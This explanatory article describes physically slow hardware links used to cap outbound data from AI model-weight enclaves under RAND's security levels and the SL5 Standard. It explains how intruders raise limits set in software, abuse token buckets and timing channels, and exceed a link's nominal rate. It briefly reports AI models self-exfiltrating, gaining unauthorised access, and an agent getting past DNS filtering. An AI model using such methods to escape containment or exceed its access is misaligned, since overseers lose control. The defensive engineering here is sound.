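# Physically Slow Hardware Links as Limits on Data Leaving an AI Model-Weight Enclave

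## Model weights, enclaves and the idea of capping outgoing data

A physically slow hardware link is a connection whose construction, rather than its settings, limits how fast it can carry data. Several proposals for protecting advanced AI systems would place such a link between the outside world and the machines that hold a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights form a very large file. If all outgoing data has to pass through a slow enough link, copying that file out takes months or years, even for an intruder who controls every computer inside.

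In March 2026, a draft security standard adopted the idea. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for "physical bandwidth limitation" on data leaving any group of machines that can read the weights of a laboratory's most dangerous models. It does not specify a rate or a device.

### The weights and their size

A large language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Different models use much the same operations but with different numbers, called weights. During training, a computing cluster processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts each weight to improve the predictions. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and knows or can work out the network's structure can run the model on their own hardware.

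*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US policy research organisation RAND, explains why the weights file deserves special protection. The weights are the product of everything expensive about building a model: the training data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing time, which by the estimates RAND cites cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and can run the stolen copy for under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), by RAND's figure. The developer can neither monitor nor restrict the copy's use. A leak is also irreversible, and RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked.

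The weights are also easier to guard than a laboratory's other secrets, because hardly anyone needs to read them in full and nobody can memorise them. By contrast, many people need to know a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, to do their jobs, and it is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take with them.

Their size follows from a simple product:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

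A model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each takes a trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). Storing each parameter in one byte halves the file size but loses some precision. RAND put the frontier models of 2024 in the terabyte range and expected them to grow substantially, though its figure for GPT-4 is based on an outside estimate.

### File size, link rate and time

Dividing the size of the file by the speed of the link gives the shortest time in which a thief can copy it out:

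time to steal = file size / outbound rate

Network engineers measure link speeds in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, with eight bits to the byte. A 1 TB file is therefore 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second would take 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days, to send it. A link ten times slower would take about three months, and so would a model ten times larger over the original link.

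This arithmetic is appealing because it holds however the intruder got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, uses information theory to make the point that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an adversary cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. Most security measures guard against particular methods. RAND lists 38 of them, from password guessing to bribery to armed break-in, and warns that strong protection against one category does nothing for the others. A limit on egress, the data leaving the protected machines for any purpose, covers every method that ends with the weights being sent out over the network.

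The formula assumes that the link is the only way out, so it does not cover a thief who carries the weights out on a storage drive. It also uses the file's full size, although an intruder may be able to compress the weights first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which borrows the idea to limit traffic between groups of AI chips, lists easy compression as a difficulty for both uses. Another assumption overstates the risk. The formula gives the intruder the link's whole capacity, but in practice ordinary traffic would compete for it, and someone might notice if that traffic stopped.

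### From upload limits to a standard

Ryan Greenblatt made the argument at length in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, in February 2024. He noted that defenders usually have to protect small things, such as a dissident's emails or a company's source code, whereas model weights are large. A developer might therefore cap the total data uploaded from its inference servers, the machines that run a finished model for its users. If the cap were low enough, even an attacker who had completely taken over those servers could not extract the weights, and the developer could still sell access to the model. If ordinary traffic required a higher cap, the attacker would still have to use a large share of the outgoing bandwidth, which is hard to do without being noticed.

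Greenblatt said he was not a security expert, and no expert had reviewed the post. He gave about a 25% chance that the scheme could fairly cheaply prevent attackers from extracting the weights unless they breached the data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without such a guarantee. He thought the main uncertainty was how much text a model generates relative to its number of parameters. He expected that similar proposals were already well known, and he credited several colleagues.

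Most of the mechanisms in the post count outgoing data. Greenblatt imagined a data centre with thick concrete walls, a single entrance, and several independent monitors reading the outgoing optical fibre through physical splitters. Some of the monitors would be built by unusual manufacturing processes to avoid any backdoor in ordinary chips. The slow link appears further down the list. The outgoing cables should be "only physically capable of a limited upload rate", so that copying the weights would take a long time even if the monitors and other restrictions failed.

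Limiting the rate of outgoing data takes simpler hardware than capping the lifetime total. A lifetime cap needs a counter that survives power cuts and that an intruder cannot reach, whereas a very simple component can limit the rate without recording what has already gone through. A rate limit also caps the total over any given period, because a link that carries at most R bits per second lets out at most R × T bits in T seconds.

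RAND's full report, published later in 2024 after a 2023 interim version, included the same measure in a wider scheme of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that a system at that level can probably withstand. SL3 is for criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 for the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 for the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND lists "hardware-enforced limits on output rate" among the SL4 measures for storing weights. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it, so the limit also applies at SL5, where RAND adds a completely isolated network for storage. Enforcing the limit in hardware follows a general rule at SL4 that software assurances and general-purpose hardware are no longer trusted at the points on which security depends.

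RAND reports a "heated debate" among the experts it interviewed over limiting the output rate of systems that can access the weights. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought it ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. RAND does not say how many held each view. Much of the disagreement about the effect on legitimate use must depend on how much output a system has to deliver, and a company answering millions of customers is in a very different position from a research group working on its own premises.

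At least one laboratory, Anthropic, has since adopted some version of the idea. Roy Rinberg and his co-authors, among them Keri Warr of Anthropic, write that the company has adopted upload limits to keep its weights from leaking out, because weights are very large and text outputs are small. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) likewise describes Anthropic as using egress limiting to get strong guarantees against theft. Its definition of egress limiting includes rate limits, content quotas and enforced message formats, all of which software can apply, so Anthropic's adoption of egress limits is not evidence that it uses a physically slow link.

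Some later writing also sets a lower goal for the cap than Greenblatt did. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post accompanying the paper on compressing model outputs, treats the cap as a backstop that gives the people and systems watching for intruders more time. A nine-day delay might then be useful, provided someone detects the theft before it finishes. An organisation that expects its detection to fail needs a much longer delay.

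### The SL5 threat model and network

The SL5 Standard is named after RAND's top security level and assumes the same adversary. Its publisher, the SL5 Task Force, began work in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. According to the task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the participants come from AI laboratories, chip suppliers, data-centre operators and government, and current best practice at the laboratories falls short of SL5. The task force aims to give laboratories the option of reaching that level by 2028 or 2029, so version 0.1 of the standard concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and custom hardware. The acknowledgements list security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, but state that being listed does not imply endorsement.

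Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The attacker spends years on the operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion and state infrastructure and access built over decades. It may recruit insiders, tamper with equipment before delivery, break in physically or exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about. Some of RAND's interviewees doubted that any system could seriously hinder such an operation. It is prudent to include at least one control that still works after such an attacker has taken over the computers, and the outbound cap is meant to be one.

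The standard is written with a laboratory close to fully automating its own AI research in mind. It argues that, at that stage, more of a frontier model's value comes from work inside the laboratory than from sales to the public. A tight cap is therefore easier to tolerate than it would be for the public service in Greenblatt's post, since the model's heaviest users can sit on the same protected network. The standard also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. Version 0.1 contains no measures specific to that case, but it notes that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against such a model.

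The architecture has two nested zones. The outer one, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to the outside world. It may span several sites, including remote offices, but every site must meet the standard's full requirements, and all the network's equipment and access points must be inside physically secured areas. The links between sites are encrypted, and each passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic.

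The weight enclaves inside this network are isolated groups of machines. Only they may hold and use the weights of "covered models", which are those the organisation has judged to need SL5 protection. Training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), inference, and the study of a model's internal workings take place in the enclaves because they require direct access to the weights. Enclaves may run only code that has passed testing and carries a valid cryptographic signature. Each enclave occupies a single building and has no direct network link to any other enclave; larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

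When an AI model acting as a researcher tests code, the code runs in a confined environment in the wider SL5 Network, outside the enclave. The enclave's software can then stay minimal, and the untested programs that research constantly produces run on machines with no access to the weights. The drawback is that instructions and results must steadily cross the enclave boundary.

The outbound cap applies at that boundary. Thiergart and colleagues describe the enclaves as "air-gapped subnetworks", but the term is loose here because managed connections let signed code in and model outputs out. A thief who got the weights through the slow link would still be inside the SL5 Network and would have to cross a second air gap, which is in principle complete.

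### What control SC-7(10) requires

The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls for federal systems. An overlay leaves the catalogue's wording in place and adds what a particular setting needs. SC-7 is the catalogue's control on protecting network boundaries, and SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", is an enhancement to it. NIST's text for the enhancement requires organisations to prevent the exfiltration of information and to test for exfiltration at a frequency they choose. NIST's discussion suggests techniques such as watching for unusual traffic, checking that messages follow the expected format and looking for hidden content. Nearly all of these techniques depend on recognising bad traffic.

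The physical limit comes from the supplemental guidance that Thiergart and colleagues added. Organisations are to prevent the theft of covered models by physically limiting the bandwidth of outbound flows from weight enclaves. The guidance describes the result as "deterministic throughput caps" that stop the weights from leaving even when nobody detects the attempt. Other measures, including bandwidth accounting, traffic analysis and monitoring for hidden messages, supplement the physical limit, which remains the "hard cap" on the loss if an intruder bypasses those measures or detection fails. The guidance sets no limit on data entering the enclave.

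The approach depends on the guidance's assumption that covered models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where that is false, organisations need alternative controls. A laboratory cannot set the cap below its own average output, so the time needed to steal the model can never exceed the time in which legitimate traffic adds up to one copy of it. If an enclave holding a 1 TB model has to send out 10 gigabytes a day, the best possible cap delays a thief who takes over the whole link by 100 days. At 1 TB a day, the delay is only one day and the cap offers little protection. The guidance therefore lists ways to keep outputs small, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave.

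The standard sets no specific bandwidth limit. Organisations calibrate the limit to the model's size and their own threat model so that theft becomes infeasible "within acceptable time scales", which the standard does not define. Appendix A lists the specific bandwidth thresholds among the open questions on network security. SC-7(10) also sets no frequency for the exfiltration tests that NIST's text calls for.

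The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has an update date of June 4, 2026, but is still labeled version 0.1. Its page on control SC-7(10), *Prevent Exfiltration*, gives the same guidance as the March text, word for word. This copy is hosted at an unofficial address, so it is weak evidence of what the Task Force has formally issued.

The guidance also treats "physical bandwidth limitation" and "hardware-enforced rate limiting" as if they were the same, but the difference affects the choice of equipment. Many ordinary network switches enforce a rate limit in hardware, at a figure that an administrator sets. Such a switch arguably provides hardware-enforced rate limiting, but it does not provide a physical bandwidth limitation, because the administrator can raise the figure.

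## Why a limit set in software can be raised by an intruder

Most rate limits on computer networks are numbers in a configuration. A program or a chip counts the outgoing data, compares the count with a stored figure and holds back any excess. Even a limit that is accurate to the byte can fail against an intruder, because anyone with the right permissions can change the stored figure. The outbound cap has to hold after an intruder has taken over the enclave's computers, so its security depends on who has those permissions and where they can use them from.

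### The token bucket

The usual method of limiting a rate is the token bucket. The limiter keeps a balance of credits, called tokens, each worth one byte. New tokens arrive at a steady rate until the balance reaches a maximum, the burst size. When a packet of 1,000 bytes is ready to go, the limiter checks for 1,000 tokens. If they are there, it subtracts them and sends the packet. Otherwise it delays the packet or drops it. A quiet link builds up a balance that it can spend at full speed, but over a long period the average cannot exceed the rate at which tokens arrive. This gives a simple bound:

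bytes sent in time t ≤ burst size + rate × t

The bound holds because the balance at the start is at most the burst size, and only rate × t new tokens can arrive before the end.

Suppose the rate is 125,000 bytes per second (1 megabit per second) and the burst size is 10 megabytes. In one day the limiter passes at most 10.81 gigabytes, of which the burst makes up 0.01 gigabytes. At that rate, a 1 TB model takes almost 93 days to transfer. But the network port behind the limiter may be able to carry 10 gigabits per second. If an intruder raises the limiter's rate to match, the limiter still works correctly, but it lets the same model through in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

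An intruder may be able to exceed the limit without changing the configured rate. Many limiters start with a full bucket, so restarting one restores the full burst allowance. Restarting this one every second would let out about 10 megabytes per second, roughly 80 times the configured rate, and the whole model would be copied out in a little over a day.

Separate limits on separate machines also add up. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of an adversary who takes over 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server. If each server had its own token bucket with the settings above, it could send 10 megabytes immediately and the other 90 over the next 12 minutes. A useful limit therefore has to apply to the combined traffic, at a point that all of it passes through.

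### Where the limiter runs and who can change it

The simplest place to put a limiter is the operating system of the machine that sends the data. On Linux, an administrator can change or remove the limiter with a single command. An intruder who controls the machine can do the same, so a limiter there gives no protection against them.

Cloud companies often put the limiter in the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server among several virtual machines. An intruder confined to one virtual machine cannot change the limit. Server administrators can change it, usually from a central console, and so can an intruder who breaks out of the virtual machine through a flaw in the hypervisor.

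Many network cards can also limit data rates. On an ordinary card, the server's software sets the limit, so an intruder who controls the server can again raise it. Some cards are separated from the server by their own processor and administrator login, but they accept updates to their firmware, the program built into the device, and an intruder could use an update to install a false version. A card may prevent this by refusing updates that lack the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, but this check doesn't stop an intruder from changing the limit in the genuine firmware's settings.

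A network switch is separate from the servers, and a well-run site does not let the servers log in to it. Administrators reach it over a dedicated management network, often through a controller that handles many switches. An intruder who gets into that controller, or into the laptop of someone who uses it, can raise the limit on all of those switches.

On a rented cloud gateway, the customer sets limits through the provider's control panel or programming interface. Anyone using an account with the right permission can raise a limit without touching the equipment. The provider's staff and systems also control all the hardware and software beneath the customer's settings.

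Moving the limiter off the machines that hold the weights improves security because an intruder then needs a second foothold, but how much it helps depends on how separate the two systems are. If the same team administers the servers and the switches with the same accounts, one set of stolen credentials gives access to both. An attacker who has reached the weights has probably already collected some administrators' credentials, and Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with years to find the rest.

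Settings can also go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past DNS filtering, which is software that restricts the internet names a machine can look up. Software controls on outgoing traffic can therefore fail against an AI model as well as a human intruder.

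A mistaken setting may go unnoticed for a long time if it also affects the records. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, one setting disabled the classifiers that block dangerous biological content for all of Anthropic's human-feedback contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. It also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have flagged.

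These cases are only indirect evidence, because none involved a rate limit or stolen weights, but they show that configured controls fail at well-funded laboratories. One remedy is to test the settings continually. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 describes automatic tests of new infrastructure code that check, for example, that two machines which should not exchange traffic still cannot. Such tests catch mistakes and make deliberate changes easier to notice, but they are also software, so an intruder with enough access can change the test along with the setting.

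### Hardware with an adjustable speed

Moving the limit into hardware helps only if the hardware's speed is fixed, and much common equipment takes its speed from software.

A standard serial port, which sends bits one after another over a single wire, is a good example because it looks so much like the slow link that a designer wants. Its speed comes from a fixed clock and a divisor, a number that software writes into the port. On the classic PC design,

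speed in bits per second = 115,200 / divisor

With a divisor of 12, the port runs at 9,600 bits per second. Each byte takes ten bits on the wire, including one marker bit before it and one after, so the port carries 960 bytes per second and a 1 TB model would take 33 years to send. An intruder who changes the divisor to 1 cuts that to under three years. Many newer serial chips have faster clocks and can reach 3 million bits per second, which would cut the time to 39 days.

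An intruder who raises the sender's speed must also change the receiver's setting, because a receiver that still expects 9,600 bits per second will read a faster stream as garbage. This may not be hard, since the intruder already needs a machine on the far side to collect the data. A fixed-clock repeater placed in the path prevents this. It is a sealed device that reads one bit per tick of its own clock, and no computer can change its speed.

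When a cable joins two Ethernet ports, each sends the other a list of the speeds it supports, and the link runs at the fastest speed on both lists. Software can shorten a port's list. If an administrator uses software to restrict a gigabit port to 10 megabits per second, stealing 1 TB takes about nine days, but an intruder who restores the full list at both ends can do it in a little over two hours. A port whose circuits support only 10 megabits per second keeps the link at that speed regardless of the software settings at the other end.

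Some designers would build the limiter from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that loads its internal wiring from a file when it powers up. An FPGA can limit traffic without an operating system or a login, which removes most of the flaws that intruders exploit. But anyone who can rewrite the memory that stores the file can install a different limiter. Some FPGAs reject files without a valid signature, and a few types can be configured only once. Clocks need checking too, because software sets the frequency of many clock chips.

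The following table ranks the options from freely adjustable to fixed at manufacture, by what someone must do to raise the limit.

| What raises the limit | Examples | Possible from a distance? |
|---|---|---|
| A command on the sending machine | Operating-system limiter, ordinary network card, serial divisor, Ethernet speed setting | Yes |
| A command on another system | Hypervisor, switch, cloud gateway | Yes, with access to that system |
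| New firmware or a new logic file | Network card with its own processor, reprogrammable FPGA | Yes, if the device accepts updates over a connection; a signature check makes it harder |
| A hand on the device | Speed set by a switch on the circuit board, memory protected by a removable jumper | No |
| Replacing a part or the whole device | Fixed crystal clock, chip programmable only once, port built for a single speed | No |

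A device belongs in the lowest row only if every part that affects its speed also belongs there. A fixed crystal achieves little if a programmable chip multiplies its frequency. An adjustable device can still be useful if its maximum speed is low enough, because the speed to plan around is the fastest an intruder can select. The classic serial port cannot exceed 115,200 bits per second at any divisor, so a laboratory content with a delay of under three years could use one and ignore the setting.

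The designs in the bottom two rows resist remote reconfiguration, but a person who can open the cabinet can flip the switch, replace the crystal or run a faster cable past the device. These designs therefore need locks, seals and guards as well. They are still a large improvement over a software setting, which a remote intruder can raise in seconds, from another country, on many links at once, and restore afterwards. To replace a component, an intruder must get into the building and risk being caught there, and the altered device remains as evidence.

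### What Anthropic has said about its limits

Anthropic has written publicly about its egress limits since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The announcement mentions more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". The accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls the bandwidth controls experimental, whereas many of the others follow established practice.

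Anthropic aimed to lower the limits over time until an intruder who had otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. When bandwidth use looks unusual, security systems can block the traffic. The scheme therefore relies on detection, whereas the physical cap in the SL5 Standard is supposed to hold when detection fails. Anthropic also reported that setting the limits required it to work out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its detection and response. It described the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which might eventually be necessary. The same report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work, but does not identify the controls affected.

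Later descriptions are shorter. Anthropic's February 2026 general risk report and the sabotage report both refer to "network-level restrictions" on transfer rates. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report still lists egress limits among ten controls, but the public version redacts caveats on six of the ten and does not identify which six.

None of these accounts specifies how Anthropic enforces the limits, what the rate is, or who can change them. "Network-level restrictions" seems more likely to mean a setting on a switch or a cloud gateway than a slow physical link. The February report lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services among the places where Claude runs, and Anthropic could not install special links in those companies' data centres without their cooperation. The lack of detail is weak evidence either way, since a company has good reason not to publish it.

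An adjustable limit would also be a reasonable choice against the attackers that ASL-3 covers, who are mainly criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. ASL-3 excludes both states that specifically target the company and insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Those are the attackers most likely to reach the controls of a well-separated switch.

Anthropic may be moving towards a setup where a physical cap would fit more easily. In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic reports that it prototyped its main workflows under "extreme security practices" and plans to run inference in isolated environments soon. The prototype mostly tested how much these practices would reduce productivity and did not focus on corresponding physical security. In May, the company still doubted that isolated networks were feasible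 within one to two years.

### The case for software limits

Most switches and cloud gateways already include software limits, so a laboratory can turn them on across several sites at little cost and in about the time it takes to plan the change. To use physical links instead, it must design, buy, test and install one at every boundary.

Software limits are also easy to correct. Few organisations know exactly how much data leaves their systems, and a cap based on a bad estimate will either interrupt legitimate work or be too high to be useful. With a software limit, staff can start high, see which jobs fail and tighten gradually. Anthropic described roughly this approach. A laboratory that fixes the rate in hardware before doing this may have to replace the hardware.

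The strongest argument for setting the limit in software is that software can tell one kind of traffic from another. An administrator can give security logs, model answers and software packages separate allowances, block unknown destinations and stop all but essential traffic during an alarm. A slow wire limits only how fast data moves, so within that limit it carries stolen weights as readily as a model's answers.

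Software can even look for weights hidden inside genuine-looking answers. The method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* repeats a model's calculation on a separate, isolated server with the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, and checks whether the model would plausibly have produced each token that the first server sent. Small differences between computers leave some room to hide data, but the best result in tests on open models left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for smuggling. For a 1 TB model whose servers send out about as much data each day, the paper estimates that this would extend a theft from about one day to more than 200. A rate cap would have to cut legitimate traffic by the same factor to achieve the same delay. The estimate extrapolates from models of at most 30 billion parameters, and the protection disappears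 if the intruder also controls the checking server.

A software limit that an intruder can raise may still be useful, because a separate monitor can sound an alarm when the setting changes or when measured traffic exceeds the set limit. The intruder then has to defeat the monitor as well, or stay under the limit and take longer.

For these reasons, a laboratory would normally use both a software limit and a physical one, with the software limit set lower. If software limits a 10-megabit-per-second link to 1 megabit per second, an intruder who removes that limit still needs about nine days to send out a 1 TB model.

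## How a slow link is built and what sets its maximum rate

A serial line rated at 115,200 bits per second runs at that rate because the equipment at both ends follows the same convention. The sender puts one of two voltages on the wire 115,200 times a second, and the receiver reads the voltage equally often. An intruder who controls both ends can ignore the convention and use the wire in any way that physics allows. To enforce the rate, a designer has to put the limit in a part of the path that the intruder cannot change.

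### The path of a bit

When a model's answer leaves the enclave over such a line, software on an enclave server writes each byte to the serial port. The port's chip adds the two marker bits and sends the ten bits one at a time. A line driver turns each bit into a voltage. Under RS-232, the usual standard for these ports, a 0 is between 5 and 15 volts and a 1 is between −5 and −15 volts. The voltage travels along a copper wire to a receiver circuit, which treats anything above 3 volts as a 0 and anything below −3 volts as a 1. A second serial chip reassembles the bytes, and software on a machine in the wider SL5 Network reads them.

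An intruder who has taken over the enclave server can choose which bytes to send, when to send them and, on an adjustable port, how fast, but is limited to the two voltages that an ordinary driver chip produces. Thiergart and colleagues, however, assume an attacker who can tamper with equipment before delivery, and that attacker could replace the driver with a circuit that produces hundreds of different voltages. The machine at the other end is probably an easier target than the server, because the wider network also runs untested research code. A designer should therefore assume that both ends are hostile, including their chips.

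The remaining part is the cable, which an intruder cannot change from a distance. But cables are rarely slow. A few metres of copper wire will carry signals that change millions of times a second, and an optical fibre can carry far faster ones.

### Why a nominal rate is not a capacity

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon showed that every noisy link has a channel capacity, a highest rate at which information can pass through it reliably. Below that rate, a clever enough encoding can make errors as rare as the sender likes. Above it, no encoding can. For a link that passes a limited range of frequencies and adds random noise, the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the capacity:

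C = B log2(1 + S/N)

- C is the capacity in bits per second.
- B is the bandwidth in hertz, meaning the width of the range of frequencies that the link passes. (In everyday use, "bandwidth" often means the data rate itself.)
- S is the average power of the signal at the receiver.
- N is the average power of the noise within the same range of frequencies.
- log2 is the logarithm to base 2, so log2(8) is 3.

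A link of bandwidth B can carry at most 2B independent pulses per second. Noise blurs nearby voltages together, so a receiver can tell apart only about √(1 + S/N) levels in each pulse. Each pulse then carries log2 √(1 + S/N) bits, and multiplying by 2B gives the capacity formula, B log2(1 + S/N).

A line that sends 115,200 two-level pulses per second needs a bandwidth of at least half that figure, or 57.6 kilohertz (kHz). Suppose the signal is 40 decibels (dB) stronger than the noise, which is realistic for a short cable. Decibels are a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB multiplies the power by ten, so S/N is 10,000:

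C = 57,600 × log2(10,001) ≈ 765,000 bits per second

With the same frequency band and noise, an attacker who controlled the equipment at both ends could therefore send data at more than six times the nominal rate by using an error-correcting code and about 100 voltage levels instead of two.

Even 765,000 bits per second understates the capacity of an ordinary cable, because nothing in the cable restricts the signal to 57.6 kHz. If the wire passes 1 megahertz at the same signal-to-noise ratio, the capacity is about 13 million bits per second, more than 100 times the nominal rate. The sender can also raise the signal power, S. Multiplying it by 100 would lift the capacity of the 57.6 kHz band from 765,000 to about 1.15 million bits per second.

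An intruder who controls only the software at each end cannot reach these figures, because standard drivers and receivers handle only two levels. The theorem gives the limit for an attacker who has also altered the electronics. That limit is the right one for an SL5 design because it does not depend on assumptions about the attacker's skill.

The theorem is also useful for suppressing unwanted links. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, considers how inspectors could check that a country's data centre was not sending out hidden signals. It proposes lowering S with metal enclosures and filters, and raising N with jammers whose noise the sender cannot predict. If the signal is 22 dB weaker than the noise, the capacity in bits per second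 falls to 1% of the bandwidth in hertz. Keeping a 1-gigahertz band below 1,000 bits per second requires the signal to be 62 dB weaker than the noise.

A designer could in principle cap a deliberate link the same way, by adding noise until its capacity fell to the chosen rate. But ordinary traffic would then need elaborate error correction, and a more powerful transmitter would raise the capacity again.

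### Where the limiting element has to go

Each quantity in the formula depends on the equipment. The sender sets the signal power, and the receiver affects the noise, since a better amplifier adds less of it. The bandwidth depends on every component the signal passes through, including the circuits at both ends. If a filter on the enclave server's circuit board sets the bandwidth, an attacker who alters the server can remove the filter. If the link is slow only because the receiving machine samples the voltage infrequently, an attacker who alters that machine can make it sample more often.

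Information cannot pass through a series of components faster than the slowest one allows, so one trustworthy component is enough to cap the rate of the whole path, however fast the rest of the equipment is. The main design rule is therefore that the limiting element, the component whose physical properties set the maximum outbound rate, must be outside the control of both ends.

The slow link is a separate box between the enclave and the wider network, and all outgoing data must pass through it. Neither side should be able to log in to it, send it updates or change its power supply, and the staff who run the computers should not hold its keys.

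### The fixed-clock repeater

The simplest device that follows the rule is the fixed-clock repeater, which needs only four working parts:

1. A comparator reports whether the incoming voltage is above or below a threshold.
2. A crystal oscillator produces a regular tick.
3. A flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, copies the comparator's output at each tick and holds it until the next.
4. A driver sends the stored bit onward as one of two voltages.

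The device discards everything else about the incoming signal. If an intruder sends 100 different voltages, the comparator reduces them to two. If the intruder squeezes ten bits between two ticks, the flip-flop copies only one. With f ticks per second and two possible outputs per tick:

maximum rate = f × log2(2) = f bits per second

With the repeater in place, the link's maximum rate does not depend on the signal-to-noise ratio. A stronger transmitter or a better receiver does not help an intruder, because the repeater removes the extra signal levels and pulses.

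A repeater that ticks 115,200 times a second therefore passes at most 14,400 bytes per second. Ordinary serial traffic gets less, because each byte needs ten bits on the wire:

115,200 / 10 = 11,520 bytes per second

An intruder can drop the two marker bits and use every tick for data. The outbound cap calculation should therefore use 14,400, which is 25% higher than the rate legitimate users get.

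The repeater's clock and the server's clock will not agree exactly. Two ordinary crystals can easily differ by 100 parts per million, which at this speed would make the repeater skip or duplicate about 12 bits every second. Serial receivers usually solve this by checking the line 16 times during each bit, but a repeater that passed on all 16 readings would raise the cap to 1.84 million bits per second. A better solution is to send the repeater's clock signal into the enclave on its own wire and have the server send each bit in step with it. The clock signal travels inwards and never varies, so the intruder cannot use it to send data out.

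In a real circuit, a little of the incoming waveform can leak through to the output, for example through a shared power supply, and a sensitive receiver might detect it. The Shannon–Hartley formula implies that a leak 22 dB weaker than the noise could carry about 10,000 bits per second to a receiver that can observe 1 megahertz of bandwidth. That would add almost 9% to the cap of a 115,200-bit-per-second repeater. The repeater should therefore have its own power supply, and an optical gap on its output would weaken the leak further.

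A device this simple is easy to test. An engineer can feed it signals that change too fast or use too many levels, and confirm that the output still takes only two values and changes only on the clock tick. This would be a sensible way to run the exfiltration tests that control SC-7(10) requires, because it directly tries to exceed the cap.

The tests apply only to the device on the bench, so the laboratory must also make sure that nobody later swaps or alters it. Thiergart and colleagues call for physically inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing. Their detailed guidance on tamper protection covers the AI chips inside the enclave but not the device that limits the outgoing rate. That device should have similar protection, because a single altered crystal could raise the maximum rate without any sign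 on the computers.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests setting the electronics of inspection equipment in transparent resin mixed with reflective particles. The particles settle in a random pattern that an inspector can photograph and compare later. A repeater would suit this treatment because it has few parts and needs no updates.

A laboratory could also put two repeaters from different suppliers in series. A hidden fault that made one faster would not raise the cap, because the other would still limit the rate. The SL5 Standard already applies this reasoning to encryption between sites. The two repeaters would need a shared tick to avoid skipped bits, and the source of that tick would need the same protection as the repeaters.

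### Information carried by timing

An intruder can also send information through the timing of messages. Suppose a limiter counts only the bytes in each message, and an intruder sends one message a second, choosing the moment to the nearest microsecond. There are a million possible moments, so the choice carries log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, on top of the message. This adds 0.25% to the information in a 1,000-byte message but 250% to that in a one-byte message. If the limiter counts an empty message as zero bytes, the intruder can send about 20 bits at a time without using any of the allowance.

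The fixed-clock repeater avoids this weakness because it sends a bit at every tick. When the enclave has nothing to send, the output is a run of identical bits. Starting a message earlier or later only changes the sequence of bits, and the limit of one bit per tick already covers every possible sequence.

Links that send data in separate messages need padding to keep the timing of the messages from carrying information. A device outside the enclave's control sends a message of fixed size at a fixed interval, for example 1,000 bytes every second, and fills any unused space with meaningless data. The messages then leave at the same times whatever the enclave does. If the receiver can distinguish filler from real data, an intruder could still signal by leaving some messages empty, but this adds at most one bit per message. Encrypting the padded stream hides the difference between filler and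 real data from someone tapping the cable.

Padding keeps the cable equally busy whether it is carrying filler or stolen weights, so a monitor that measures the amount of traffic on the cable cannot detect theft. The laboratory has to measure the real traffic before the filler goes in, at a point that the enclave's computers do not control.

### Comparing the options

Designers could build the slow path from several kinds of equipment. The table lists the speed ordinary users would see with each kind and the part that sets that speed.

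| Link | Ordinary rate | What fixes the rate | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial line with optical isolation | 11,520 bytes/s at 115,200 baud | The serial chips' settings and, less sharply, the isolator | Software can often change the settings; the isolator passes intermediate levels |
| The same line with a fixed-clock repeater | 11,520 bytes/s, or 14,400 without marker bits | The repeater's crystal | Someone with physical access can replace or bypass it |
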